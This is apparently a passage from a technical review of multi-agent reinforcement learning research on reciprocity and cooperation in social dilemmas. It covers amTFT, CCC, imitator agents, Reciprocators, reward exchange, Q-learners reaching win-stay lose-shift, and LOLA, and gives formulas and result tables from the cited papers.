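| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
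| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, two amTFT agents playing each other get most of the benefit of cooperation. amTFT is also the only strategy against which a partner scores higher by cooperating than by defecting. A partner that always cooperates with it earns 65 points, compared with 32 for one that always defects.

Those 32 points are still far more than the 2 a defector earns against another defector, and amTFT loses 14 points in the same games. This makes amTFT much easier to exploit than tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of the loss probably comes from the threshold and some from the repeated returns to cooperation. Longer punishments would reduce the loss but make every false alarm more harmful. In Coins, joint cooperation is worth 66 points more per game than joint defection, so joint defection has to last roughly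 a sixty-sixth of the game to cancel the 1 point gained from a stolen coin.

The Pong result is less certain. The paper's table of match results implies a Safety of −4 and an IncentC of 0 for amTFT, which would mean that its partner gained nothing by cooperating. The same two researchers reused the trained Pong players in a companion paper, where amTFT had a Safety of −5.2 and an IncentC of 2.6. A partner probably does gain by cooperating with amTFT in Pong, but only slightly.

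### Why judge moves by their value

Grim trigger scored almost the same as constant defection, even against a copy of itself. A player in Coins can often reach the same coin by several equally short routes, and separately trained policies may choose different ones. Grim trigger treats the first unexpected step as defection, so two players trying to cooperate soon defect for the rest of the game.

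amTFT doesn't react to such differences, because a different route to the same result gives the partner no extra reward and d averages zero. This also makes it better suited to partners who never trained alongside it, such as people, who will rarely choose exactly the moves a network would.

Grim trigger judges actions instead of value and never forgives, and the comparison with amTFT doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. A forgiving agent that judged actions would have done somewhat better than grim trigger. But it would still have punished harmless steps repeatedly, so the case for judging by value doesn't depend on this comparison alone.

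### A fixed agent as teacher

Testing an agent against a fixed defecting policy may miss weaknesses that a learner would find. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore had an untrained, selfish learner play Coins repeatedly against a "teacher" whose strategy never changed.

The learner found it could take all the coins when its teacher always cooperated. It learned to do the same against a teacher that always defected, but more slowly, because the defector reached most coins first and left it little to learn from. Against amTFT, it learned to cooperate. Both players earned more with an amTFT teacher than with one that always defected, so even a designer who cares only about their own agent's score does better with amTFT than with a purely selfish agent.

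This is the best evidence in the paper that a built-in reciprocal rule can change how a partner learns. The learner was naive, with no reward term for cooperation, and it was free to look for ways to cheat. However, the evidence comes from only one game. The researchers also tried the experiment in Pong, but their training method was unstable at the settings they needed.

The agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), which were trained to match their partners' degree of cooperation, fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation in Coins. The paper attributes the difference to clarity, Axelrod's fourth property, because an agent that switches between two very different policies gives a learner a stronger signal about the consequences of defecting.

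### Watching only one's own reward

amTFT has to see each of its partner's actions and predict their effects. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, removed both requirements. Their agent, known as CCC, has the same two policies but decides between them by looking only at its own average reward so far. It cooperates while the average is above a threshold and defects otherwise:

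threshold = (1 − a) × (its average when both cooperate) + a × (its average when it cooperates with a defector)

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. In the prisoner's dilemma with a = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points a round.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in very long games, if the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward for joint cooperation. They also prove that if the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the agent eventually defects all the time, and the partner's average can't exceed the reward for joint defection. Both results require a game in which long-run average rewards don't depend on where play begins, so no early event can permanently lower them.

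The proof also assumes that the agent loses nothing by mixing some defection into its play against a cooperator. Peysakhovich and Lerer give a counterexample in which cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching between the two stays in the middle and earns nothing. They address this with one threshold for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, which makes the agent stay with each policy for longer.

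A partner can still exploit the agent, because the guarantee covers only partners who push the agent's average below the threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a partner who defects in slightly under one round in ten keeps the agent's average just above 2.7 and earns almost 3.2 itself, compared with 3 for always cooperating. A long record of cooperation also delays the agent's response. After 100 rounds of joint cooperation, it would take 12 defections in a row to bring the agent's average below 2.7.

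When cooperation has broken down, the partner can restore it by cooperating while the agent defects, which raises the agent's average reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". In this respect CCC is closer to tit-for-tat than amTFT is, since the partner has to give up some reward before the agent will cooperate again.

The agent was tested in a game called Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side, swim across and become mature. A player gets 1 point for catching a young fish and 3 for a mature one, so cooperating means letting young fish go for the other player to catch later. The agent can't see whether its partner does the same, but it can count the mature fish that arrive.

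Fish appear at random, so a cooperative partner may still send few fish for a while. To allow for this, the researchers simulated many games between cooperators and based the threshold on the tenth-percentile result instead of the average. CCC cooperated with cooperators and with other CCC agents, and it soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting it.

### When harm is rare and large

Peysakhovich and Lerer then compared CCC with amTFT in Pong, along with a "risky" version in which conceding a point costs 20 points with a probability of one in ten and otherwise nothing. The expected loss is still 2 points, but most of the time the victim of a defection doesn't lose anything. These are the scores:

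| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: Safety | Pong: IncentC | Risky: SelfMatch | Risky: Safety | Risky: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did as well as amTFT with much less computation. In the risky version, it was about half as exploitable as an agent that always cooperates, and its partner did better by defecting, because games of 1,000 steps were too short for the losses to show up reliably in CCC's average reward. amTFT still deterred defection because it responds to the partner's expected gain as soon as the partner acts. CCC would catch up in a long enough game, but this doesn't help much when a single loss can be disastrous.

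CCC can also make the opposite mistake and punish a partner for bad luck. People did something similar in an experiment Peysakhovich and Lerer describe, in which one person divided money by choosing between two dice, one likely to give an even split and the other an uneven one. Participants' reactions depended heavily on how the die landed, although only the choice of die showed what the person had intended. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent should combine both kinds of evidence. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, go further and base their account of reciprocity on the ability to infer what is in a partner's mind. They criticise tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift as inflexible because neither can do this.

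### Disagreement about what counts as cooperation

Both agents use a policy trained to maximise the sum of the two players' rewards as their standard of cooperation. Another designer could reasonably choose a different goal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) argues that agents like amTFT can then fail even though both sides want to cooperate.

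Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. A designer who wants the largest total will train an agent to choose B, and one who cares most about the worse-off player will train it to choose S. Tossing a shared coin is also defensible because it gives the highest product of expected rewards. If two companies train their agents separately on different principles, the agents earn nothing when they meet. amTFT doesn't respond to this, because a partner who insists on S gains nothing by it and so never accumulates a debit.

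In a second game, a version of Coins, amTFT does respond, but wrongly. The players must step onto a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and one benefits more than the other. Each "disagreement coin" belongs to a single player. Always taking cooperation coins gives the largest combined reward, but a fairer rule would let the disadvantaged player take a disagreement coin now and then. An amTFT agent trained to maximize the combined reward treats this as defection and punishes it.

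Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. They then paired agents that had trained separately and scored each pair on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the best possible result by one of the two standards.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts: total | Second player accepts: equality | Second player accepts: either |
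|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Pairs with the same standard did well. When the players had different standards, cooperation collapsed in only one of the two ways of assigning them, probably the one that gave each player the standard that favoured it. In the other, each player was willing to accept less than its partner would have allowed, so they had nothing to dispute.

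The "either" agents are a modified amTFT that Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive. Each has a list of acceptable standards. If its partner seems to be following another standard on the list, the agent chooses again at random instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour that none of the standards would justify. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making one player adaptive raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player was adaptive.

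An agent that accepts either standard will always end up with equality when its partner accepts only equality, so designers have a reason to build agents that accept only the standard they prefer. Stastny and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If two standards each lead to an equilibrium, and both players do worse when they follow different ones, then a player can't earn more in the mismatch than it would under the standard it prefers less. An agent that guaranteed itself more would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, and a partner could exploit it.

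The objection limits where these agents work, but it doesn't undermine the results in symmetric games such as Coins, where separately trained agents usually agree about what cooperation is. Lerer and Peysakhovich had acknowledged the problem and pointed out that a designer can train the cooperative policy on any objective, but this helps only if the other designer chooses a compatible one. The evidence for the remedy is also limited, since Stastny and colleagues tried only two standards and let each agent know its partner's rewards exactly. Agents that don't know each other's rewards would find it harder to tell whether a partner is following a different standard or using one as an excuse to be selfish.

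### Later versions

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* identifies three more situations that are difficult for amTFT. The agent may not have an accurate model of the game to simulate. Games with several players may not have a single cooperative policy, for example when some players have to clean a river while others gather food. Cooperation may also come in degrees, which an agent with only two policies can't match.

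*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that can cooperate to different degrees. The researchers trained a cooperative and a defecting policy and blended them, so that an agent at degree 0.6 gives 60% weight to the cooperative policy's action probabilities and 40% to the defecting policy's. A separate network estimates the partner's degree from its behavior, and the agent then sets its own degree slightly higher. In both games tested, two agents that started out defecting gradually reached full cooperation this way.

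When the partner kept switching between cooperating and defecting, the agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, but it detected the changes less accurately when they came quickly. Blending could also have the problem of the agent stuck in the middle of the room. Wang and colleagues checked that more cooperative blends raised the joint reward in their two games, and a designer would need to repeat that check in any new game.

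Reciprocity is harder with more than two players, because the player who receives help may be unable to return it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies four players in a circle: A can help only B, B only C, C only D and D only A. Copying fails here because B cannot help A. The paper's agent estimates who can help whom and who is currently helping, and uses these estimates to decide whom to reward. It did better than selfish behaviour where the two-player method failed, but it had trouble making these estimates accurately. It also needs a separately trained policy for every combination of players it might help.

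Other researchers use switching agents to test new learners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of games for evaluating agents with unfamiliar partners, includes several in its version of Coins. If the learner takes three coins of the wrong colour within 150 steps, one partner defects for the next 150. Another responds to the same offence by first spending 75 steps in a spiteful state. These partners count visible offences instead of estimating gains, which is simpler but works only where the designer can define an offence in advance.

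*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to see the partner's rewards or to train beforehand. The agent predicts the partner's next action and uses its own Q function to estimate the reward it would get in the partner's place. It adds this estimate to its own expected reward to learn a cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn a defecting one. Both players must have the same actions and the same kind of incentives, though their payoffs can differ. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what it expected from a cooperator, and defects for a fixed number of steps when the total gets too high. The total can't go below zero, so earlier cooperation can't offset later defections, as it can in the published amTFT algorithm.

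Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a learner that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, two PPO learners ended up defecting and together earned 2 points a round. A PPO learner and the switching agent together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, even though both were still learning. When the agent always used its cooperative policy, the PPO learner exploited it and earned 3.7 points to its 0.7. This extends the fixed-teacher result to a teacher that starts without a finished strategy. But the designer now has to tune the length of the punishment instead of having the agent calculate it from the partner's gain, so the punishment isn't guaranteed to make cheating unprofitable.

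The benefit also largely disappeared in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. Two PPO learners scored a combined 14 points, compared with 16 for a PPO learner paired with the switching agent and 18 for one paired with the always-cooperative agent. Scores varied enough between runs that this order is uncertain. The players' main difficulty was dividing the work, and an agent that defects to punish its partner also stops doing its own share.

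## Agents rewarded for matching their partners' behaviour

amTFT and its relatives decide when to retaliate by following a rule that a person wrote. A designer can instead make reciprocity part of the reward and leave the agent to learn how to carry it out. Tom Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, training two kinds of agent together. An *innovator* is selfish and learns only from the game's own reward. An *imitator* gets the game's reward minus a penalty, which grows with the gap between how nice it has been and how nice the innovator has been.

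### The penalty

At each step, the imitator's extra reward is

−(imitator's N − innovator's N)²

N is a player's niceness, a running total in which older actions count for less:

N = n₀ + γn₁ + γ²n₂ + …

Here n₀ rates the player's latest action, n₁ the one before it, and so on, and γ is a discount factor below 1. In the simpler version of the imitator, the researchers wrote the ratings by hand. In Coins, they rated taking the other player's coin −1 and every other action 0. They scaled the penalty to a set share of the imitator's total reward and tuned that share for each game.

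An imitator also loses reward by being nicer than the innovator, and two players who steal every coin they can reach incur no penalty, so the penalty doesn't in itself favour cooperation. Cooperation has to come from the innovator, which learns in training that the imitator steals back and that it earns more by leaving the imitator's coins alone. The imitator has to respond within the same game, or the innovator can't learn that its own actions caused the response.

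The discount factor sets the balance between retaliation and forgiveness. Suppose the innovator steals one coin and neither player steals again for k steps. By then, the innovator's niceness has recovered from −1 to −γᵏ. If the imitator now steals a coin, its own niceness drops from 0 to −1, which narrows the gap between them only if γᵏ is more than one half. The imitator therefore has six steps to retaliate at γ = 0.9 and 68 at γ = 0.99. After that, stealing would increase the penalty, although the imitator would still gain a point from the coin. A low γ makes the imitator forgiving, but if γ is too low, the time for retaliation runs out before the imitator can reach a coin.

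### Learning what counts as nice

Hand-written ratings require the designer to know which actions do harm. The other version of the imitator learns this with a "niceness network", which makes two predictions of the imitator's future discounted reward. V(s) is the prediction given the innovator's situation s, and Q(s, a) also takes account of the innovator's action a. The rating is the difference:

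n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action is nice if it leaves the imitator better off than the innovator's usual behaviour in that situation would. The network learns from the innovator's states and actions and the imitator's own rewards, so the imitator doesn't need to observe the innovator's rewards.

The imitator rates its own actions by feeding them through the same network as if the innovator had taken them. This is valid only if the two players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even Coins required swapping the coin colours in the innovator's view to make the players interchangeable. The network also can't rate actions that the innovator rarely takes, so an added term discourages the imitator from taking them.

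After training in Coins, the network rated taking the imitator's coin at −0.35 on average and everything else at almost exactly zero. In the illustrated game, it also rated steps towards the imitator's coin negatively, so it had learned to interpret a kind of step that an agent that copies moves literally can't.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

In Coins, an innovator and either kind of imitator together earned more total reward than two selfish agents, and a larger share of coins went to their owners. Neither pair did as well as amTFT, which responds more clearly to theft, though the comparison is rough because Eccles and colleagues rebuilt the game. They suggest that an imitator could respond more sharply by matching the extremes of the innovator's recent behaviour instead of a fading average, but they did not test this.

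Unlike amTFT, an imitator doesn't need a model of the game or two fixed policies, so the researchers could also test it in two five-player games where players see only part of the map. Each test had one innovator and four imitators.

- **Cleanup**, like CleanUp-Lite, gives players points for apples but nothing for cleaning the river that the apples depend on. The hand-written measure counts cleaning actions.
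- **Harvest** also rewards eating apples, but they grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. The hand-written measure rates each apple eaten by how many others were close to it, up to three.

In Cleanup, groups with either kind of imitator cleaned much more and earned much higher group rewards than five selfish agents. The niceness network did almost as well as the hand-written measure, although it had to learn that cleaning helps others. In a typical game, the innovator went to clean from time to time, and several imitators joined it.

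In Harvest, the selfish agents did worse as they became better at collecting apples, because they used up the supply earlier in each game. Their average collection time was 0.1 of the way through a game, compared with 0.5 for a group that collects evenly throughout. Groups with imitators also did worse at first, but then recovered. Groups whose imitators used the hand-written measure recovered sooner and further, which makes sense because these imitators reciprocated clearly from early in training.

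To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, the researchers trained a separate model to predict the players' actions in Cleanup and measured how much each player's behaviour influenced the predictions for the others. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 between other players. With the niceness network it was 0.35, compared with about 0.2 for other pairs in the same group and 0.27 among selfish agents. Imitators using the niceness network therefore seem to reciprocate much more weakly, even though their group earned nearly as much.

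### What the cooperation depends on

Eccles and colleagues removed parts of the imitator's reward in Cleanup. Imitators that only avoided actions the innovator rarely took did no better than selfish agents. This is expected, because copying a partner's general habits gives the partner no reason to behave well. Imitators with only the niceness penalty solved the problem in some runs, but less reliably than those with the full reward.

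They also put several copies of an innovator that had learned to cooperate into the game without imitators, and let them keep learning. Cleaning and group rewards soon fell. The innovator had learned to clean because cleaning increased its own reward when others reciprocated, and the copies stopped when nobody did. A designer who wants selfish agents to keep cooperating therefore has to keep reciprocators among them for as long as they are learning.

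The make-up of these groups also favoured reciprocity, because four of the five players responded to a single innovator. With several innovators, an imitator would have to choose whose behaviour to match. Refusing to clean punishes everyone in the group, including those who have done their share, so an innovator would bear only part of the consequences of its own selfishness.

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people play the same cleaning game. Groups succeeded when players could recognise one another and track each person's contributions, but anonymous groups cleaned little. Agents showed the same difference when trained with a reputation reward, which penalised them for contributing less than the group average and, to a lesser extent, for contributing more. Both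 people and agents succeeded by taking turns.

According to Hughes and colleagues, anonymity would probably not affect imitators like those Eccles's team trained, since they don't need to recognise individuals to cooperate. If so, those imitators are a poor guide to what people do in groups. An agent that has to win people's cooperation in a group may need to make its own contributions visible as well as respond to theirs.

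### Unequal players and circles of help

An imitator can't rate its own actions with the niceness network when the players have different abilities or goals. Morri and colleagues' agent, which also judges its partner's outcome with its own Q function, can cope with some inequality. In one prisoner's dilemma, the first player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the second's were 9, 7, −2 and −4. Two copies of their cooperative agent still reached full cooperation. This is evidence that an agent can take an unequal partner's point of view, but it doesn't show that the agent can reciprocate with a selfish one, because both copies were trying to help each other.

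Changing the point of view doesn't work when one player can't help the other. Eccles and colleagues suggest that indirect reciprocity, in which someone else returns the help, may suit unequal players better. The switching agent of Le Gléau and colleagues, a graph-based version of tit-for-tat, works this way.

They tested it in a game called Collect, in which four players each have their own room. A coin gives its owner 2 points no matter who picks it up, and a player who picks up someone else's coin loses 1. In the circular version, each room contains only coins that belong to the next player around the circle. Each player can give the next player 2 points by giving up 1, and everyone gains overall if all four do so.

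The agent estimates who can help whom, uses those estimates to look for a cycle that leads back to itself, and adjusts how much it gives along that cycle according to how much it receives. The table compares it with ordinary tit-for-tat trained by the same method. IncentC and Safety mean the same as for amTFT, but with three other players instead of one. All scores are per 100 steps.

| Strategy | Pairs: joint reward | Pairs: IncentC | Pairs: Safety | Circle: joint reward | Circle: IncentC | Circle: Safety |
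|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | −15.7 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −15.5 | −1.0 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 12.5 | −1.6 | 5.8 | −18.0 | −1.2 |
| Graph-based tit-for-tat | 67.1 | 16.8 | −1.2 | 65.3 | 18.8 | −0.4 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 | 67.8 | −17.8 | −15.2 |

When players could help each other in pairs, the two kinds of tit-for-tat did about equally well. In the circle, only the graph-based version both cooperated and made cooperation worthwhile for the others.

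The agent's performance depends heavily on good information. In another test, it scored 14.5 on IncentC and 0.3 on Safety in the circle when the researchers told it who could help whom and who was doing so. When it had to infer this from the players' movements, the scores fell to −16.0 and −14.1, almost as bad as those of an unconditional cooperator. The high scores in the table resemble those of the informed agent, so they probably show how well the rule works once the problem of recognising cooperation is solved.

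### Keeping a balance

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built an agent called a Reciprocator, which keeps an account of who owes whom. It estimates the *influence* of each action, meaning how far the action raises or lowers the other player's expected return compared with what the acting player usually does. Its balance with the partner is

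new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner

and its extra reward at each step is

old balance × its influence on the partner

If the balance is negative, the Reciprocator gains by harming its partner, and if the balance is positive it gains by helping.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this produces tit-for-tat. This example uses the usual payoffs, counts only the current round, and assumes that each player normally cooperates half the time. If the partner defects while the Reciprocator cooperates, the Reciprocator gets 0 instead of an expected 1.5, so the partner's influence on it is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of an expected 3, so the Reciprocator's influence on the partner is +2. The balance is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the partner cooperates in the next round, the Reciprocator earns an extra 5.25 by defecting and loses 5.25 by cooperating. Defecting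 also returns the balance to zero. If both players defect instead, the balance stays at −3.5 and the Reciprocator still has a reason to punish. As with tit-for-tat, the partner has to accept a loss before cooperation resumes.

The Reciprocator estimates its partner's return separately from its own, so in principle the two players needn't be alike. Unlike an imitator, however, it has to see its partner's rewards.

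In Zhou and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation was worth −1 a round and joint defection −2. Two naive learners scored −1.98 each. When a naive learner played a Reciprocator instead, the learner scored −1.06 and the Reciprocator −1.03. The Reciprocator also played more sophisticated learners that try to steer their partners, and the most successful of these did only slightly better than it did, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In Coins, a naive learner came to prefer its own coins when it trained with a Reciprocator, and two Reciprocators quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone.

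However, an agent that measures influence against expectations gives its partner no credit for reliable cooperation. When the researchers estimated rewards from sampled games, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. As the naive learner settled into cooperating, its cooperation became expected and no longer counted as a positive influence. The reciprocal reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner for the game's ordinary reward. The reciprocal reward brought it back to cooperation only when the relationship deteriorated. The niceness network also rates actions against expectations, so it could have the same problem with a very predictable innovator.

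### How Reciprocators did in a later comparison

In November 2026, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, included the Reciprocator in tournaments to test a new learning method of their own. The agents continued to learn between matches. The Reciprocator's results varied greatly from game to game:

| Game | Reciprocator's place | Its average reward | Best average among the others |
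|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7th of 9 | 1.64 | 2.18 |
| Chicken | 1st of 7 | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| Stag Hunt | 7th of 7 | 2.76 | 3.67 |
| Coins | 5th of 5 | −0.56 | 0.33 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator earned less than each of its eight partners. Against a naive learner it averaged 1.08 points to the learner's 1.93, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Lack of information can't explain this, because Lee and colleagues gave it the partner's policy and payoffs and 2,048 practice matches before each update. They had also checked beforehand that the Reciprocator's released code could shape a naive learner, and it did in all eight runs. The tournament differed from that check in using other payoffs, a fast-learning partner and only 50 matches, and any of these could be responsible. When they followed the published formula instead of the released code, the check failed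 in all eight runs, so the formula may not fully describe the agent behind the original results.

The Reciprocator's win in Chicken is not a success for reciprocity either. In this game, two drivers head towards each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets 1 point and the other gets 4. If they crash, both get nothing. Two entrants almost always went straight. The Reciprocator averaged 0.82 points against each of them while they averaged more than 3, so it must usually have swerved. Most other entrants crashed into these two and earned close to nothing against them.

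The result in Coins is weak evidence because each contest lasted only 16 episodes, and the Reciprocator takes about 25 to affect a partner's behaviour. The Reciprocator did better with copies of itself, coming second in self-play both in the prisoner's dilemma and on average across four games. Reciprocal rewards seem more dependable when both players have them than when one player has to change a selfish partner's behaviour quickly.

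### Exchanging rewards

A reciprocal reward also has to be weighted correctly against the game's own reward, and Zhou and colleagues chose the weight by hand. The reciprocal reward is the product of two influences, so multiplying every payoff by ten would make it a hundred times as large but the game's reward only ten times as large. An agent that reciprocates well at one scale may therefore reciprocate at the expense of the game's reward at another.

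In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents avoid this by exchanging differences in reward. After each step, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest reply it sent.

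Suppose one player has always defected and the other has always cooperated, with the usual payoffs, and only the defector reports. The reply is 0 − 5 = −5. The defector's reward falls from 5 to 0, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 5. Joint cooperation still gives 3 each and joint defection 1 each, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does. Altmann and colleagues prove that this incentive to cooperate remains when all the payoffs are shifted or scaled together, but not that agents will always learn to cooperate. In larger groups, the lowest reply comes from the neighbour with the lowest average, so the most exploited player determines the penalty.

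This works only if every agent reports its rewards honestly and trains on the adjusted ones. A company could leave the exchange out of its own agent and keep the gains from defecting. The method therefore suits agents under common control, such as a fleet of delivery robots, better than agents from competing developers.

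## Training experiments with no reciprocal rule built in

Imitators and Reciprocators cooperate because a designer gave them an extra reward for it. If agents learned to reciprocate from their own rewards alone, designers wouldn't have to define niceness, tune the weight of a second reward or persuade competitors to adopt the same scheme. Agents do learn this in some training experiments, but the result depends heavily on whom they train with and what they assume about those partners.

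### Learning with a fixed partner

In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained agents with Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After each round, it moves the estimate for its latest action towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for its best next action. These learners cooperated with a fixed tit-for-tat partner, but less reliably with each other.

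A fixed tit-for-tat partner makes the learner's problem easy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* treats it as a decision problem with only two states, because the partner always copies the learner's last move. If future rewards carry enough weight, a learner that finds the best reply will keep cooperating.

An agent can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat without becoming a reciprocator, because unconditional cooperation is an equally good reply and a partner who never defects first gives the learner little reason to practise retaliation. This reasoning assumes that the partner's strategy is fixed, which isn't true when the partner is learning too.

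### Why two naive learners defect

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple condition for when a naive learner will move towards cooperation. In the donation game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the player cooperates and q after the player defects. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the partner reciprocates. Each extra act of cooperation costs the player c and brings back br on average, so it pays only if

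br > c, or r > c/b

Learners cooperate with tit-for-tat because it has r = 1. But two agents that start training together usually play almost at random at first. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r averages zero. When c/b is one half, only one in eight random partners reciprocates strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Both learners therefore typically start to cooperate less, which leaves even less reciprocity for either to respond to.

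Lerer and Peysakhovich reach a similar conclusion in an appendix to their paper on amTFT. When agents can choose among many policies, constant defection tends to attract learners from a wider range of starting points than the policies that sustain cooperation. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift may both be equilibria, but self-play rarely gets near them.

### Q-learners that find win-stay, lose-shift

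Some naive learners do cooperate. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied Q-learners that remember one round, to explain why simple pricing programs sometimes learn to keep prices high. They used a strict form of self-play in which both players choose their moves from a single table of estimates.

Learning can settle on only three policies in this setting: always defect, win-stay lose-shift, and grim trigger. A Q-learner compares its two actions in every situation, including those that arise only by accident, so it can keep only a policy that picks the best action in all of them. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this requirement, which is essentially subgame perfection, so learning can't settle on it.

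Bertrand and colleagues prove that a pair can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift if its initial estimates are optimistic enough. Without any random exploration, this happens in two steps:

1. Both players defect, and their estimate for defecting after joint defection falls towards its true value. If their estimate for cooperating there is higher, they eventually try it. They now cooperate after joint defection but still defect after joint cooperation, so they alternate between the two.
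2. While they alternate, their estimate for defecting after joint cooperation also falls, because joint defection always follows. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, they go on cooperating.

The players always make the same move, so neither ever experiences a lone defection. The final policy does retaliate against a lone defection, but only because it keeps that response from the original policy of always defecting. One table controls both players, which makes it easy to discover that both do better when both cooperate. The agents have learned to cooperate for that reason, rather than because their partner would punish them for defecting.

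With the usual payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift narrowly fails to be an equilibrium, so learning can't settle on it. The experiments used other payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6. Agents were likely to cooperate when they learned in small steps and explored little, but those that took random actions too often never cooperated.

The result also held for a small neural network. Bertrand and colleagues first trained it for 500 iterations against a random partner, which taught it to defect but left its estimates fairly optimistic. It then played itself and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. Their proof requires the players to share a table, but they cite simulations in which players that learned separately also played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

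Without memory, cooperation between Q-learners is less stable. *Learned Collusion* (2023) examines two learners that each keep only one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting. They sometimes cooperate for a while, but their play becomes disorganised, their estimates fall, and they return to a long period of defection. Neither can respond to the other's last move, so their cooperative periods aren't reciprocity.

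### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) kept the agent's reward selfish but changed how it learns. With their method, LOLA, the agent chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other player will learn, which researchers call opponent shaping.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that would raise V₁ if θ₂ stayed the same:

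change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the size of its learning step. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise the reward it will have after its partner has taken one naive step of size η. Working this out approximately adds a second term:

change in θ₁ = δ × [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The factor ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent would gain if its partner changed policy. The last factor measures how much the agent can alter its partner's incentive to make that change. Their product is large when a small change in the agent's policy would encourage the partner to learn something that benefits the agent.

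In the prisoner's dilemma, this pushes the agent towards tit-for-tat. Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of −1 for joint cooperation, −2 for joint defection, 0 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone, so cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Suppose that both players begin by tossing a coin each round. In a long game without discounting, the formula changes the agent's chances of cooperating in these directions:

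| | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Naive term | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Added term | +2η | −2η |
| Total when η = 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

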